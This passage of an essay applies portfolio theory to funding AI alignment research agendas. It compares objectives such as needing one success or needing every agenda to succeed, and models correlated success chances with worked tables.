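| 80% | 21% | 94% |

Few people could say whether their confidence in such an assumption is 80% or 90%, yet the advice for the two figures is very different. The calculation probably exaggerates the danger, since some methods might still work if one or two assumptions fail, and the assumptions may tend to hold or fail together.

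The estimate of t will usually be less reliable than the estimate of s, because fewer people have examined a neglected agenda. A funder should therefore shrink t towards the average more than s before comparing it with the break-even figure. Otherwise the funder may credit an agenda for being different when it has only been examined less.

### When one success isn't enough

So far the example has assumed a first-success objective. This suits Scientist AI fairly well, since a safe replacement for agents that pursue goals would make many other methods less necessary. Other agendas have different aims. Arb Research describes the goals of debate, such as helping people supervise strong systems, as necessary but probably not sufficient for safety. It describes activation engineering, which steers a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity, as one more partial method to use alongside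 others.

If each success reduces the danger by the same amount regardless of the others, the contributions add up as they do for shares, so a risk-neutral funder has no reason to pay for variety and should choose the agenda with the higher chance of success. If both agendas must succeed, two in the same family do so with probability s × a, and two in different families with probability s × t. The funder should therefore stay within one family unless the outside agenda's chance of success, t, is at least a. The table gives the break-even value of t under each objective, again with s = 0.2.

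| a | One success is enough | Successes add up | Both must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.195 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With a = 0.8, if one success is enough, an outside agenda with a 10% chance of success is clearly a better choice than a second agenda from the same family with a 20% chance. If both funded agendas must succeed, the second agenda from the same family is better than even an outside agenda with a 70% chance. A plan that needs every part to work is therefore more likely to succeed if the parts depend on the same assumption than if they depend on several different ones.

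Markowitz's objective applies most directly to the middle column. If each success is worth 1 and λ is 0.5, a funder with a = 0.4 would accept an outside agenda with a chance of 0.14 instead of 0.20, provided it is certain that some approach can work. But the funder has no market price or past decision from which to estimate λ for this purpose, so its value would be another guess.

A realistic plan probably combines these objectives. Developers may need one working method for training a model and another for checking it, with several candidates for each. Suppose a funder can support four independent agendas, each with a 20% chance of succeeding. If the plan needs only one of them to succeed, its chance of success is 59%. If it needs one training method and one checking method, funding two agendas of each kind gives a 13% chance, and funding three of one kind and one of the other gives 10%.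 Six of the ten most promising areas in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues concern better evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Evaluations can reveal problems without fixing them, so a funder who worked down that list could support many ways to check a model but few ways to improve it.

### Why a small funder should look at the whole field

The benefit of alignment research doesn't depend on who paid for it. A small funder should therefore ask how a grant changes the field's chances of success rather than how well it balances the funder's other grants.

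The variance formula supports this. Suppose a grant makes up 1% of the field's spending, has the same variance as the rest of the field's work, and has a correlation of 0.3 with it. In units of that variance, the grant's own variance adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to the total, while its covariance with the rest adds 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.0059, about 60 times as much.

The same is true when one success is enough. In another invented example, every agenda has s = 0.2 and a = 0.4, and other funders already support five agendas in one family. If some approach can work, the field has a 46% chance of at least one success. A small funder can support two more agendas, either in that family or in other families that have no funding yet.

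| The small funder's two grants | Chance that at least one of them succeeds | Increase in the field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the crowded family | 32% | 2.5 points |
| One in the crowded family, one in an empty family | 36% | 12.0 points |
| Both in the same empty family | 32% | 17.2 points |
| One each in two empty families | 36% | 19.4 points |

Splitting two grants between the crowded family and an empty one looks better than putting both in the empty one if a funder considers only its own results, but it is clearly worse for the field as a whole. A small foundation that gives all its money to one neglected approach may seem badly diversified and still do more to diversify the field than a foundation that copies the field's existing mix.

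When a family is crowded, an outside agenda can also be of lower quality and still be worth as much as another agenda in the family. With five agendas already in the family, the break-even chance is 16% if a = 0.22, 3% if a = 0.4, and practically zero if a = 0.8. At a = 0.4, then, an outside agenda with a 3% chance is worth as much as a sixth agenda in the family with a 20% chance. This is a good answer to the argument from convergence, because the people who converge on a family can be right that it is the best one even when the most useful grant is outside it.

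But other funders may react. If a large foundation was about to support the neglected agenda, a small funder who gets there first mostly frees the foundation's money for something else, so the effect depends on where that money goes. Several small funders may also notice the same gap and together give more than it needs. Funders can avoid some of this by sharing their plans. Estimates of how many people work on each agenda, such as Arb Research's, also help, though ranges as wide as 10 to 100 people make it hard to tell how crowded an agenda is.

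### Three rules for guessed inputs

A funder who doesn't trust the guesses enough to optimize can divide the money equally among agendas. An equal split can't give a huge share to an agenda whose chance of success was overestimated, but the result depends on how the funder draws up the list of agendas. Splitting the money equally among Dung and Mai's seven techniques would give 43% to the three that share nearly all their weaknesses.

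Equal shares also don't reflect how much money each agenda can use. Splitting $40 million among 21 agendas would give each about $1.9 million. That is more than $600,000 per person for the three people on the learning-theoretic agenda, but only about $10,000 to $19,000 per person for the 100 to 200 people on reverse engineering. A share may also be too small for an agenda to make progress, and an agenda may benefit from concentrated funding, as some energy technologies do.

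Krakovna mentions an alternative, a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. This avoids relying on small differences in unreliable scores and lets the funder pay for each chosen project in full. But an ordinary lottery reproduces, on average, the mix of applications. If 40 proposals pass the check, including two from a neglected family, and the funder can afford eight, that family has a 64% chance of getting nothing.

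The second rule is to reserve a minimum share of the budget for each family, say 15% for each of four, and divide the remaining 40% by judgment. This resembles the fixed category budgets that many companies use, but it lets the funder give more money to the agendas that look best.

Research agendas need to be grouped by the assumptions they share, not by their usual labels. Dung and Mai, like many others, classify weak-to-strong generalization as scalable oversight, along with debate and amplification. But it has exactly the same weaknesses as RLAIF. A funder who reserved money for scalable oversight could spend it all on weak-to-strong generalization and gain little protection against the failure of RLHF.

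Like those company budgets, minimum shares can force a funder to support weak work. Suppose the best available project in a small family has a 12% chance of success, and the reserved money could instead pay for a second project in the main family with a 20% chance. The small family's project is 40% less likely to succeed, so under a first-success objective it is the better choice only if the correlation between projects in the main family exceeds 0.4. If the funder doubts that it does, it should hold the money until the small family produces a better proposal. For a large funder, minimum shares with this exception seem better than an equal split, because they use knowledge about shared weaknesses, which is one of the few useful inputs available.

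The third rule is to keep every portfolio that could be best under some credible set of beliefs, as in the robust energy budgets. Suppose a funder can support two of three agendas. A and B belong to the same family and have a 20% and an 18% chance of success. C belongs to another family and has a 12% chance. The funder thinks that if the family's assumption holds, A's chance of success, a, could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.8, and B's is 0.9a.

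| Agendas funded | a = 0.22 | a = 0.4 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 34.0% | 30.8% | 23.6% |
| A and C | 29.6% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| B and C | 27.8% | 27.8% | 27.8% |

Funding A and C is always better than funding B and C, so the funder can discard the B and C portfolio. Both remaining portfolios include agenda A, so it should get money immediately. The choice between B and C then depends only on whether the family's assumption has more than a 43% chance of holding. If it does, B is the better addition, and otherwise C is. A panel of specialists could discuss that question much more easily than a full table of correlations.

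This works here because everyone agrees that A is better than B. If one credible specialist thought B was better, B and C could also be the best pair, and no agenda would be a certain choice. Alignment researchers disagree about much more than that, including whether whole families of agendas have any chance of success. The funder could keep the set small by leaving out extreme opinions, but people with extreme opinions are the main advocates for some of the most neglected agendas.
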